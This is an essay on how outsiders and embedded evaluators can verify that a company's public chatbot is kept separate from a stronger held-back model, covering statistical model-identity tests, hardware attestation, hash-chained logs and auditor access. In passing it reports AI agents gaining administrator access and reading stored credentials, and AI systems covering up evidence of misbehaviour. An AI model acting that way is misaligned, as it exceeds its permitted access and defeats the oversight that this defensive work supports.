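Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to care about safety or only about profit. A company that cares about safety would hold back a given model 90% of the time. If the model is expensive to serve, a company that cares only about profit might hold it back 60% of the time. Seeing the model held back then multiplies the odds that the company cares about safety by 1.5, which raises the observer's confidence from 50% to 60%. If the profit-minded company would have held it back only 10% of the time, the same decision raises that confidence to 90%. The numbers are invented, but in general, holding back a model is weaker evidence of concern for safety when a profit-minded company would be likely to do it too.

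Stratechery argues that Anthropic truly believes its safety reasons, and that they keep turning out to suit its business. When Anthropic released Fable 5, for example, it began keeping all usage data for 30 days, even from businesses it had promised not to keep data from. The company said it needed the data to stop people from getting around its safeguards and would not train on it, but the data would be very valuable for training if it changed its mind. Stratechery also concludes that Anthropic's leaders want power over everyone, which is much more than a data policy and some hidden limits can show. Its narrower point is sound, since people who sincerely believe they are being careful can still find it easiest to be careful when that benefits their business.

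### Behaviour that would separate the motives

The best evidence that a company has a non-commercial reason for holding back a model is a sacrifice that a business motive would not explain. A clear case would be holding back a model that is cheap to serve while no rival has anything comparable. The company would not be doing this to save computing power, and it would be giving up a lot of money by waiting, because customers would pay a high price for a model they couldn't get elsewhere.

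A company that keeps its strongest model private may be protecting its lead, since imitators most want to copy a model that nobody else has. How the company uses the model in the meantime can help show whether this is the reason. A company protecting its lead would use the model freely in its own products and research, whereas one that feared the model would limit its own use too.

| What the company does | Motive that it counts against |
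|---|---|
| Keeps holding the model after it becomes cheap to serve | Saving computing power |
| Keeps the model out of its own products and its research on stronger models | Protecting a lead |
| Lets outside testers publish results that make the model look less remarkable | Attracting attention |
| Releases the model once it passes a test announced in advance | Keeping the model for itself |

Mythos Preview does badly on the first row because it was expensive from the start. It does better on the third, since AISI's published results suggested a more limited danger than Anthropic's own account had. Anthropic's later rule against using a new model for capabilities research for 14 days is a small step towards the second. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra isn't evidence against the company protecting a lead, because it kept the model as a line of research. The fourth row needs a test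 that outsiders can read before the company knows the result. No company that held back a model in 2026 had such a test.

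## How to show which model answered

A company that keeps its chatbot separate from a stronger model may have to convince outsiders that it has done so. At a minimum, that means showing that an answer came from the lighter model it named. Outsiders can test this themselves by studying the chatbot's answers, but they can get much better evidence if the company cooperates, for example by publishing a fingerprint of the model's weights or letting someone repeat its calculations.

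Developers often buy access to models through resellers, and much of the research addresses the risk that a reseller charges for an expensive model while running a cheap one. With decoupling, people may instead suspect that a chatbot said to run on the lighter model sometimes uses the stronger one. The same methods apply, but a test that detects weaker substitutes may be worse at detecting stronger ones.

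### Asking the chatbot its name

A chatbot generates its reply to "Which model are you?" the same way it generates any other text. It may have learned a name in training or read one in its system prompt, and the company controls both. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several open models about their identity 500 times each. The replies gave the model family and developer but no technical details. When asked directly for details such as size, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling three other companies' models that they were Meta's Llama generally changed their replies, though some occasionally contradicted the prompt.

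A lighter model and a held-back one may share a family name, so even a chatbot's truthful reply when asked which model it is may not distinguish them. A model name in a server's records is only slightly better evidence because the company decides which model the name refers to, as with the Muse logs.

### Comparing the chatbot with a trusted copy

Two models that answer the same prompt many times will favour different words, even if both answer well. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test that needs only the text of the answers. It has four steps:

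1. Collect answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, asked for a continuation of up to 50 tokens, and took an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source.
2. Measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets of answers.
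4. Estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

The distance is

**distance = R + S − 2B**

R is the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, S is the average between two answers from the service, and B is the average between one answer from each. If the same model wrote all the answers, a mixed pair is about as similar as any other pair, and the distance is close to zero. If R and S are both 0.30 and B is 0.24, on a scale where identical answers score 1, the distance is 0.12.

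To find out whether 0.12 is large, the tester can mix all the answers together, split them at random into two groups and calculate the distance again. If 12 of 1,000 such shuffles give a distance of at least 0.12, chance would produce a distance that large about 1.2% of the time, a percentage called the p-value. A tester who flags every service with a p-value below 5% will wrongly flag about one honest service in 20.

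At this sample size, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered version of a model, such as a quantised one (stored with less precise numbers to save memory). Complete swaps were easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test caught every swap except some between Llama models, where it succeeded about 75% of the time. That exception matters for decoupling because a company's lighter and held-back models are likely to be closely related.

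Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. Each test cost less than $1. A difference doesn't prove that the service swapped the model, since quantisation or a software bug can also change the answers.

### Cheaper and more accurate tests

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses simple choices instead of long answers. The test asks five questions, such as a request to pick a number or a colour, 50 times each. Even when asked to choose at random, models have strong preferences, which differ from model to model. The invented example below shows how one question could expose a swap.

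| Colour | Trusted copy, 1,000 answers | Service, 50 answers | Expected from the service if the models match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 700 | 20 | 34.3 |
| Green | 200 | 20 | 10.5 |
| Red | 100 | 10 | 5.2 |

The expected numbers come from combining both sets of answers. The tester then adds up the differences for the service and the trusted copy:

**χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected**

The total is about 19.9. With three colours, chance would give a total that large about once in 20,000 tests. If the service had answered blue 33 times, green 11 times and red 6 times, the total would have been 0.4, which could easily happen by chance.

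Some questions distinguish a given pair of models much better than others, so Miao and colleagues combine the five p-values in a way that gives the smallest ones the most influence:

**T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − p)]**

**combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π**

If one question has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.0005. A simple average would be 0.4, which would hide the evidence from the first question.

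Miao and colleagues swapped each of 16 models for each of the others, 240 swaps in all, and their test clearly separated the swaps from honest services. For the four models they examined more closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. It cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus a one-off charge of up to 96 cents to collect answers from the trusted source.

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) test whether a service runs the model it claims to by asking about facts at the edge of that model's knowledge. They first ask the official model obscure questions and keep those it answers consistently, whether or not the answers are right. A repeated mistake is especially useful because another model is unlikely to make the same one. They then ask the official model again to estimate how often its answers change, and flag a service whose answers differ from the original ones significantly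 more often. Claude Opus 4.6 differed from its own earlier answers 4.3% of the time, while a service that one reseller sold under that name differed from them 47.9% of the time.

The test caught all 155 swaps that Fang and colleagues counted. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials of honest services or in 28 more that September. With none in 44 trials, the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 7%. But the 155 swaps exclude most cases where the service ran a more expensive model than it advertised, because a dishonest reseller has no reason to do that. Fang and colleagues report catching most of those swaps too, which is a weaker result than the perfect score but the one that matters for decoupling.

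#### What an alarm is worth

Error rates are easier to judge when the tester knows which model is running. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set up three honest services and three that secretly ran another model. *Model Equality Testing* wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest cases and missed 18.67% of swaps. LLMmap, which identifies a model from its replies to specially written questions, wrongly flagged 3% and missed 5%.

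Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap on 24 services from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed the identity check. When swaps are this common, a failed check probably means the service ran the wrong model. But if only one service in 100 ran the wrong model, a test with LLMmap's error rates would raise about three false alarms for every swap it caught. A failed check on a large lab's service would therefore justify further investigation, but not an accusation of lying. A pass isn't conclusive either, because it covers only the answers collected during the test.

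### Hidden settings and occasional use of another model

A chatbot usually adds instructions, search results and other material to what the user types, and these can change its answers without changing the model. Fang and colleagues tested honest services under six settings, including customer support and medical triage. *Model Equality Testing* raised false alarms in 29 of 30 trials, while the method from Fang and colleagues raised none. Miao and colleagues also found that changing the settings could make an honest service fail their test. A tester therefore needs to know the chatbot's settings or use questions whose answers barely depend on them.

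Routing causes the opposite problem, because the stronger model may answer too few of the test questions to be noticed. Cai and colleagues found that *Model Equality Testing* was no better than chance at detecting a quantised model that supplied 20% of the answers. Fang and colleagues could detect a substitute 95% of the time only when it handled at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models. If a company gave the stronger model one request in 1,000, a test with 250 requests would have only a 22% chance of reaching it even once:

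1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22.

A single answer would barely change the statistics anyway.

The choice of questions matters even more if the company routes by difficulty. Picking a colour is easy, so a router that sent only hard problems to the stronger model would pass Miao's test every time. Testers should include long coding tasks and other requests a router would be likely to divert. They should also make the questions look ordinary, because a company that recognises a test can send it to the lighter model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, do this by using real users' prompts and asking each one only once. For each of 100 prompts, they rank the service's answer among 100 answers from a trusted copy by how typical its wording is of that model. If the models match, the answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking.

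Zhu's test mostly failed to detect models quantised to 8 bits per number, a mild form of compression. This matters little for decoupling, because the lighter model is still the same model after slight compression.

### A closed model offers no trusted copy

All these comparisons need a source of answers that the tester already trusts. Fang and Miao's teams mostly used the developer's official service or another known provider, which works for testing a reseller. The official service isn't enough for testing the developer itself, because a match between the company's chatbot and its API would show only that both probably run the same model, which could be the stronger one.

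Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited to open models because the tester needs a local copy. A company could publish the lighter model's weights, but then anyone could remove its safeguards. It could instead give a copy to an independent testing body such as AISI, which would compare the chatbot's answers with the copy's. The testing body would need enough computing power to run the model and enough security to prevent its theft.

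Outsiders can compare a service with its own past even without a copy of the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it gives to possible first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary a little between requests, but a change in their average can reveal even a single step of further training. The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year.

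Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method for services that return only text, using the first token of each answer. Neither method identifies the new model. Such a test might have shown the day Bard's answers changed in March 2023, but not whether Google had switched to PaLM or retrained LaMDA.

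### Fixing the weights with a published hash

With the company's help, an outsider can check the model itself as well as its answers. The company first commits to one set of weights by running the weights file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and publishing the string. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that produces the same string. The string doesn't reveal the weights, and formal commitment schemes usually mix in a secret random number to make sure of this.

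Hashing takes little compute and works for models of any size. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A computer that hashes one gigabyte a second would hash the whole model in a little over two minutes.

The hash alone doesn't show which model answered, because the company could publish the hash of its lighter model and use another model to answer users. The hash becomes useful when an inspector later checks a file on a server against it, or when another method ties an answer to it. The hash also doesn't show what the committed file can do. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) warns in its subtitle of "computationally trivial weights", meaning that a company could commit to a file that isn't a real model. With decoupling, the danger is that the company commits to the held-back model and calls it the lighter one. An independent tester therefore has to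 measure the abilities of the model whose hash the company publishes.

### Attestation by the hardware

Attestation links the published hash to the model a computer is running. Some processors can create a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or alter through ordinary software. The company loads its program and the lighter model's weights into this area. The hardware hashes the program, and the program checks the weights against the published hash. The chip then uses a secret key that the manufacturer installed to sign a statement of what is running. The user's device checks the signature and opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, so another server can't answer in its place.

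Users no longer have to trust the company about which model is running, but they do have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Since the company owns the machines, they also have to trust that nobody has physically tampered with the chips. The company must also publish the program's code or show it to an inspector, because a program that forwards questions to another model could still have a valid signature.

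Protection causes a modest slowdown on recent hardware. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced total output by less than 3%, though users waited about 16% longer for the first word. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that protection reduced output on H100 chips by 4% to 8%. They also ran Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters in protected areas of ordinary Intel processors.

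The largest chatbots run each model across many chips, and the statement covers the whole calculation only if every chip is protected. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) proposes instead that an unprotected graphics chip do the heavy computation while a small protected component checks its results before using them. Users then have to trust only that component and the code inside it.

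Attestation can also connect a running model to its test results. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the hardware runs a safety test inside the protected area and signs the result, so an operator can later prove that the model in use is the one that was tested. A lab could use this to show that the public is using the model that independent testers found to be less capable. The prototype used a quantised model, and it was slow and expensive because it ran on an ordinary processor.

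### Re-running a sample of answers

An inspector with a trusted copy of the lighter model can repeat some of the chatbot's work. Asking the same question again isn't enough, because models choose words partly at random, and small rounding differences can change an answer even without that randomness. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one experiment, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers over 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even though it always chose the most likely token.

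Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by sharing the random numbers. In a common method of choosing the next token, the software adds a random number to the model's score for each possible token and picks the one with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. If the company records the seed, the inspector can add the same numbers to the scores from the trusted copy.

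Suppose the trusted copy scores "Canberra" 2.0 and "Sydney" 1.5, and the seed produces 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the lighter model should have written "Sydney". If the chatbot wrote "Canberra", the inspector records

**gap = highest total − total for the token returned = 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3**

One small gap could be a rounding error, but many gaps in a long answer suggest that another model wrote it. With an honest provider, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. The method distinguished a model from its 4-bit quantised version almost perfectly within 300 tokens, and a different model should usually be easier to detect. The tests included models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, and differences between types of chip made small deviations harder to detect in the larger one.

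Checking an answer costs less than writing it, because the inspector can feed in the whole text at once instead of generating it token by token. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in speed at three to five times. The inspector also needs to check only a random sample. If another model wrote one answer in 1,000, a sample of about 3,000 would include at least one of its answers 95% of the time:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

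This is a big improvement on outside tests, which can't recognise a single substituted answer.

The company has to fix each seed before answering and log every answer. It must also commit to the log before the inspector chooses the sample, or it could leave out answers from the stronger model. The inspector also needs the users' prompts, which raises privacy problems that random sampling reduces but doesn't remove.

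Other methods compare a model's internal calculations instead of its choice of words. These can work with only a few tokens, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider can produce the text by any means, run it through the approved model afterwards and hand over the resulting calculations, which will look correct. A lab could therefore pass such a check with answers written by its held-back model. Re-running the choice of words with a fixed seed prevents this, because the text has to be what the lighter model would have written.

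The inspector doesn't always need to take the weights away. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that records traces of a model's work and later checks randomly chosen pieces of it inside a trusted execution environment. Each check covers only a small part of the model, so it fits within the environment's limited protected memory, which Jin and colleagues see as a barrier to running large models there in full. They report modest overhead.

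### Zero-knowledge proofs of an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. *Hollow-LLM Attack* describes how this works for a language model. The company publishes the model's architecture and a commitment to its weights. For each prompt, it returns an answer and a proof that the answer came from running that architecture with those weights. The user checks the proof without seeing the weights.

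Relying on this proof means trusting the mathematics, the software that implements it, and whoever confirmed that the committed weights belong to the lighter model. It does not require giving an inspector a copy of the model or trusting a chip manufacturer. The proof may also leave out some steps, such as the random choice of words, and the company should state which.

The main problem is how long the proofs take to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove each token from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and another that takes 803 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model. Even at the faster speed, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days, not counting the time needed to commit to the weights. This is still an improvement on a 2022 system, cited by Gao and colleagues, that took 41 minutes for a single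 prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters. But a chatbot would need proofs thousands of times faster to keep up with a conversation.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) reports that its framework can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The proofs' size and checking time don't grow with the model. That helps users, but the company still has to produce the proofs. For now, a lab could use zero-knowledge proofs for a few important answers, but attestation or re-running would be more practical for a public chatbot.

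### Testing whether one model came from another

Proving that the lighter model wrote an answer doesn't show whether a held-back model helped train the lighter one. Tests of ancestry check for this using similarities that unrelated models wouldn't share.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether one model descends from another by giving both random prompts and counting how often their outputs match. It also compares the suspected parent with control models that have no known connection to it. If the suspected child matches the parent significantly more often than the best-matching control does, that is evidence of descent. The method relies on further training usually changing a model only slightly, so it suits modified copies better than new models that learned from another model's answers.

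*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of a model's training data to test whether another model descends from it. Models tend to retain more from examples late in training than from early ones. If another model, or text it generated, shows traces of the same order, the second model probably descends from the first. Because the data was shuffled randomly, an unrelated model would match the order only by chance. The developer has to disclose the order to whoever runs the test.

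Distillation is harder to detect because the student may share no weights with its teacher. *Stemma* (2026) treats distillation as one way a model can derive from another, and looks for fine-grained patterns of behaviour that derived models often inherit. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models using 250 short calculations on each, and works even when they share no weights. Its map of which models resemble each other can suggest pairs to test more closely.

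All these tests are hard to use on two models from the same company. The lighter and held-back models probably learned from much of the same data, and Gao and colleagues found that models from one family often write alike regardless of size. A resemblance could also mean that the stronger model was derived from the lighter one, or both from an older model. The best controls would be models the company finished before the held-back model existed. If the new lighter model resembles the held-back one much more than the controls do, distillation becomes a more likely explanation, though newer shared data could have the same effect.

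Ancestry tests also require running the held-back model, so ordinary outsiders can't do them, but evaluators working inside the company could. Even these evaluators could miss the held-back model's role if it only graded the lighter model's work or selected its training data, since neither necessarily makes the two models strongly resemble each other. Ancestry tests are therefore most useful for checking a company's training records, which remain the main evidence of a link between the two models.

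### The methods compared

| Method | What it can show | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot | The name the chatbot gives | The company hasn't supplied a false name |
| Statistical comparison | The answers tested resemble those of a trusted copy | The settings match, and the company doesn't treat test questions differently |
| Tracking over time | The service has changed since an earlier date | The tester has earlier results to compare with |
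| Published hash | A file is the one the company committed to | Someone has tested the committed model, and another method links it to the answers |
| Attestation | A known program with the committed weights is running on the machine that answers | The chips are sound, and someone has checked the program |
| Re-running a sample | The sampled answers are what the committed model would have written | The inspector has a trusted copy, the log is complete, and the company fixed the seeds in advance |
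| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced a particular answer | The cryptography is sound, and the committed weights belong to the lighter model |
| Ancestry test | Two models resemble each other more than the controls do | The controls are suitable, and the tester can run both models |

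## How to show that no connection to the stronger model remains

Identity tests and attestation can show that the lighter model wrote certain answers or was running on certain machines. But a company that says its chatbot has no connection to a held-back model is making a claim about every answer, including those nobody checked, and a single overlooked route to that model would make the claim false.

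### How many questions an outsider would have to ask

A tester can send the chatbot probes, meaning questions that the stronger model sometimes answers in a way the lighter one can't. Let q be the share of requests that reach the stronger model, and r the chance that its answer gives it away. If the probes are independent of one another, the chance of catching the stronger model at least once in n probes is

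**1 − (1 − qr)ⁿ**

Suppose 1% of requests reach the stronger model and half of its answers would reveal it. Each probe then has a 0.5% chance of exposing the connection, so the tester needs about 600 probes for a 95% chance of detecting it at least once. If only 0.01% of requests reach the stronger model, the tester needs about 60,000. When detections are rare, the number of probes needed is close to 3/(qr), where q is the share of requests that reach the stronger model and r is the share of its answers that would reveal it.

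A serious tester could ask 60,000 questions, but false alarms would be a problem. If one in 1,000 of the lighter model's answers looked like the stronger model's work by chance, the test would produce about 60 false alarms.

| Share of requests that reach the stronger model | Probes needed | Genuine detections expected | False alarms expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 3 | 6 |
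| 0.01% | 60,000 | 3 | 60 |

In the last row, the tester has to pick out three real detections from about 63 suspicious answers. Harder probes would help, because the lighter model would rarely succeed at them by luck. One example is the Cooling Tower attack, which only Mythos Preview completed. But even Mythos Preview usually failed at it, and a public chatbot's filters would probably block the task.

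If the tester finds nothing, the result only sets an upper limit on the share of requests that reach the stronger model. After 600 clean probes, the tester can be fairly confident that this share is below 1%. But even at 0.01%, a chatbot that gets 100 million requests a day would send 10,000 of them to the stronger model.

The formula also fails if the company chooses which accounts get the stronger model, instead of choosing request by request. If 1% of accounts always get it, a tester with one account has a 99% chance of never reaching it, however many questions that account sends. The tester would need about 300 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one is in the group. Delegation also makes detection harder, because the lighter model writes the final text and r may be very small. If only 1% of delegated answers were revealing, the case in the first row of the table would require about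 30,000 probes.

All these calculations fail if the chatbot system recognises testers. If it detects 90% of the probes and sends them to the lighter model, the tester needs ten times as many, and if it detects all of them, no number is enough.

### Permissions, networks and logs

Someone inside the company can check what has access to the held-back model. This is much less work than testing the chatbot with every possible question, because only a limited number of people and programs should have permission to call the held-back model.

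OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already describes some of the necessary controls. It says OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logs. Only authorised staff can use the interfaces to these models, and the models run in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. OpenAI also uses outside security audits. These controls mainly protect against thieves and dishonest insiders, but the same records could support a claim that a chatbot is separate from a stronger model. The records would need to cover software as well as staff, because a chatbot calls a model through a program's account. The framework doesn't list which of OpenAI's products may call an unreleased model, and it covers internally used models only "in some cases".

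#### Looking for a path

Permissions that look correct individually can together connect the chatbot to the held-back model. An auditor can check for this by drawing a map with a point for every machine or service and an arrow wherever one can send requests or data to another. The two are separate if no chain of arrows joins them. In a hypothetical case, the chatbot may call a search tool, the search tool may call a summariser, and the summariser may call whichever internal model is best. No single permission links the chatbot directly to the held-back model, but together they do.

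The auditor has to trace data going both to and from the held-back model. If that model writes answers into a database it shares with the chatbot, those answers could reach users even if the chatbot never sends it a request.

A company can simplify the map by putting the held-back model on dedicated machines. Anthropic has begun requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This helps show separation if an auditor confirms that the held-back model is in such a cluster and the public chatbot is not.

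A map drawn from documents will contain mistakes, so someone should also try to break the separation. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. A similar team could start with the access that the chatbot's servers have and try to get an answer from the held-back model. If the team failed, that would be much better evidence of separation than the map, though it wouldn't prove that no route exists.

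#### Logs that are hard to alter

Permissions show what could happen, while logs record what did. A log is useful evidence only if nobody can quietly edit it afterwards. A hash chain, in which every entry includes a hash of the entry before it, makes editing visible:

**hash of entry i = H(hash of entry i − 1, contents of entry i)**

H is the hash function. If someone changes Tuesday's entry, its hash changes, and so does the hash of every later entry. A company could give its latest hash to an outside body each night, and that body could later detect any change to the earlier log without having read it.

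The chain cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. METR argues that companies should treat the tools that record AI systems' behaviour as security-critical, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The Hugging Face incident supports this argument. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems and read hundreds of stored credentials, and the company took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The logging system should therefore run where neither the held-back model nor the staff who operate it can change the records.

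### Matching every request to a model

Bookkeepers find missing money by comparing two records of the same transactions. A company can do this with requests. The chatbot's entry point counts everything that users send, and the servers behind it count what they did with it. Here is an invented day:

| What happened to the request | Number |
|---|---|
| The lighter model answered | 970,000 |
| A filter refused | 20,000 |
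| An error or timeout ended it | 9,900 |
| **Total explained** | **999,900** |
| **Requests received** | **1,000,000** |

The 100 unexplained requests are 0.01% of the total, and at that rate an outsider would need 60,000 probes. The discrepancy may be a counting error, but the auditor now has 100 specific requests to investigate.

This comparison wouldn't reveal delegation, because the lighter model still answers every delegated request. To detect delegation, the auditor also needs to compare the held-back model's total output with the output of approved internal jobs. If the held-back model's servers generated 500 million tokens in a day and approved jobs account for 495 million, the remaining 5 million are enough for 5,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. The token count should come from the servers' hardware or a separate metering system, since a program that hides a request could also omit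 its tokens.

A copy of the model on an unlisted server would not appear in either account. If the company encrypts the weights, every server that loads them needs a decryption key, so a record of which servers received the key shows the auditor where the model could be running.

Companies do overlook large amounts of traffic. Anthropic failed to notice for 11 months that its bioweapon filters weren't running on contractors' chats, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. The gap didn't involve a hidden link to a stronger model, but comparing the number of chats with the number of filter checks each day would probably have exposed it in the first week. Anthropic had no obvious reason to want this gap, so even a sincere statement that no route to the stronger model exists is weak evidence if nobody has counted the traffic.

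### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Outsiders can't inspect any of these records unless the company gives them access. In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators who could check whether a company is "actually following" the practices it claims, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such evaluators could check a company's claim that it keeps a chatbot separate from a held-back model.

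Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

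Customer data and model architecture are off limits, however. METR might be able to check permissions, key records and total request counts, but it presumably couldn't read users' prompts. An inspector needs those prompts to re-run a random sample of the chatbot's real answers. Anthropic could ask a sample of users for permission to share their prompts, or run the comparison on a sealed machine that gives evaluators only the result.

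#### What deep access has already revealed

No one can check a separation without knowing that a held-back model exists. METR's work at Anthropic shows how much insiders' access helps. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report identified three recent unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had disclosed the first, Model 2, in August.

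Access also matters for measuring the gap between public and private models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress had stayed at its earlier pace, apart from a jump at Mythos. That view can't be defended once the internal models' scores are included. METR estimated that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

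But readers of the report couldn't check most of the evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to METR, Anthropic had removed most of what METR found most useful, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he defended them as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap "to go faster", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

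That defence is reasonable for research methods, but it would justify much less secrecy about separation. An evaluator can report that 100 requests in a million were unexplained, or that no public product has a key to the model, without teaching a competitor how to train one. Heavy redaction is also avoidable. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

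#### The complaint about incomplete access

Altman made the same promise as Amodei in September, but the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November offer less. Zvi describes short pilot projects with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators get access to some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, but not to its Slack messages. OpenAI also limits whom they can talk to. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

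That last omission matters most here, because keeping the chatbot separate from the stronger model is a commitment. An evaluator who studies one training run for signs of misbehaviour has no reason to look at the chatbot's router. Evaluators are also restricted in what they can publish. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, say that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

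thezvi welcomes the evaluators' work but argues that companies across the industry haven't delivered the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect and find the access expensive and annoying to provide. A separation audit could get by with less, since it needs complete access to only a few kinds of records, such as permissions, keys, request counts and training sources, and far less access to the company's research.

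The research team's small size is another problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell expects a team that small to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. This is a strong objection to a general audit, but six people could plausibly check a single claim about one chatbot.

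AI tools could help evaluators with the reading. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to its Slack channels, documents and code, and used it to check whether a draft risk report misrepresented or left out what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and that Anthropic published the criticisms, including that one section was too reassuring. The review included the caveat that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. For a separation audit, evaluators would do better to use another developer's model, or at least to check the findings by hand.

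Payment affects independence too. Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work and already has a joint business group with the company, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Several leading labs have signed a White House accord that commits them to independent auditors, but the accord is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what those auditors see.

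### Licensed auditors

California has started to regulate who may do this work. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a register of AI auditors and a higher tier of state-approved "independent verification organisations". According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors can't have a financial interest that would impair their objectivity, and they can't check their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who had significant responsibility for the audited subject at the company in the previous 12 months.

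Neither law requires an AI company to have an audit, although an audit may reduce its legal liability. Registration becomes compulsory only in 2029, and Newsom has since brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The laws define an audit as a check of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Decoupling is voluntary, so an audit might leave it out unless the company had written its promise to decouple into a safety framework that the law requires.

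Newsom's executive order of 18 September could lead to stronger verification. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the order asked experts to advise on placing a verification organisation inside each frontier lab and on requiring independent checks of the labs' safety filings. Amodei has proposed a federal version, in which a government agency or government-approved outsiders would carry out tests and audits.

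### Employees who report a hidden route

An engineer who maintains the router would be among the first to see a connection to the held-back model, and may know of one that no auditor has found. Kwon and Casper describe how California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious risks if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A routing engineer might not qualify. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports and give monthly updates on the investigation. New York's RAISE Act, as they describe it, has no equivalent protection.

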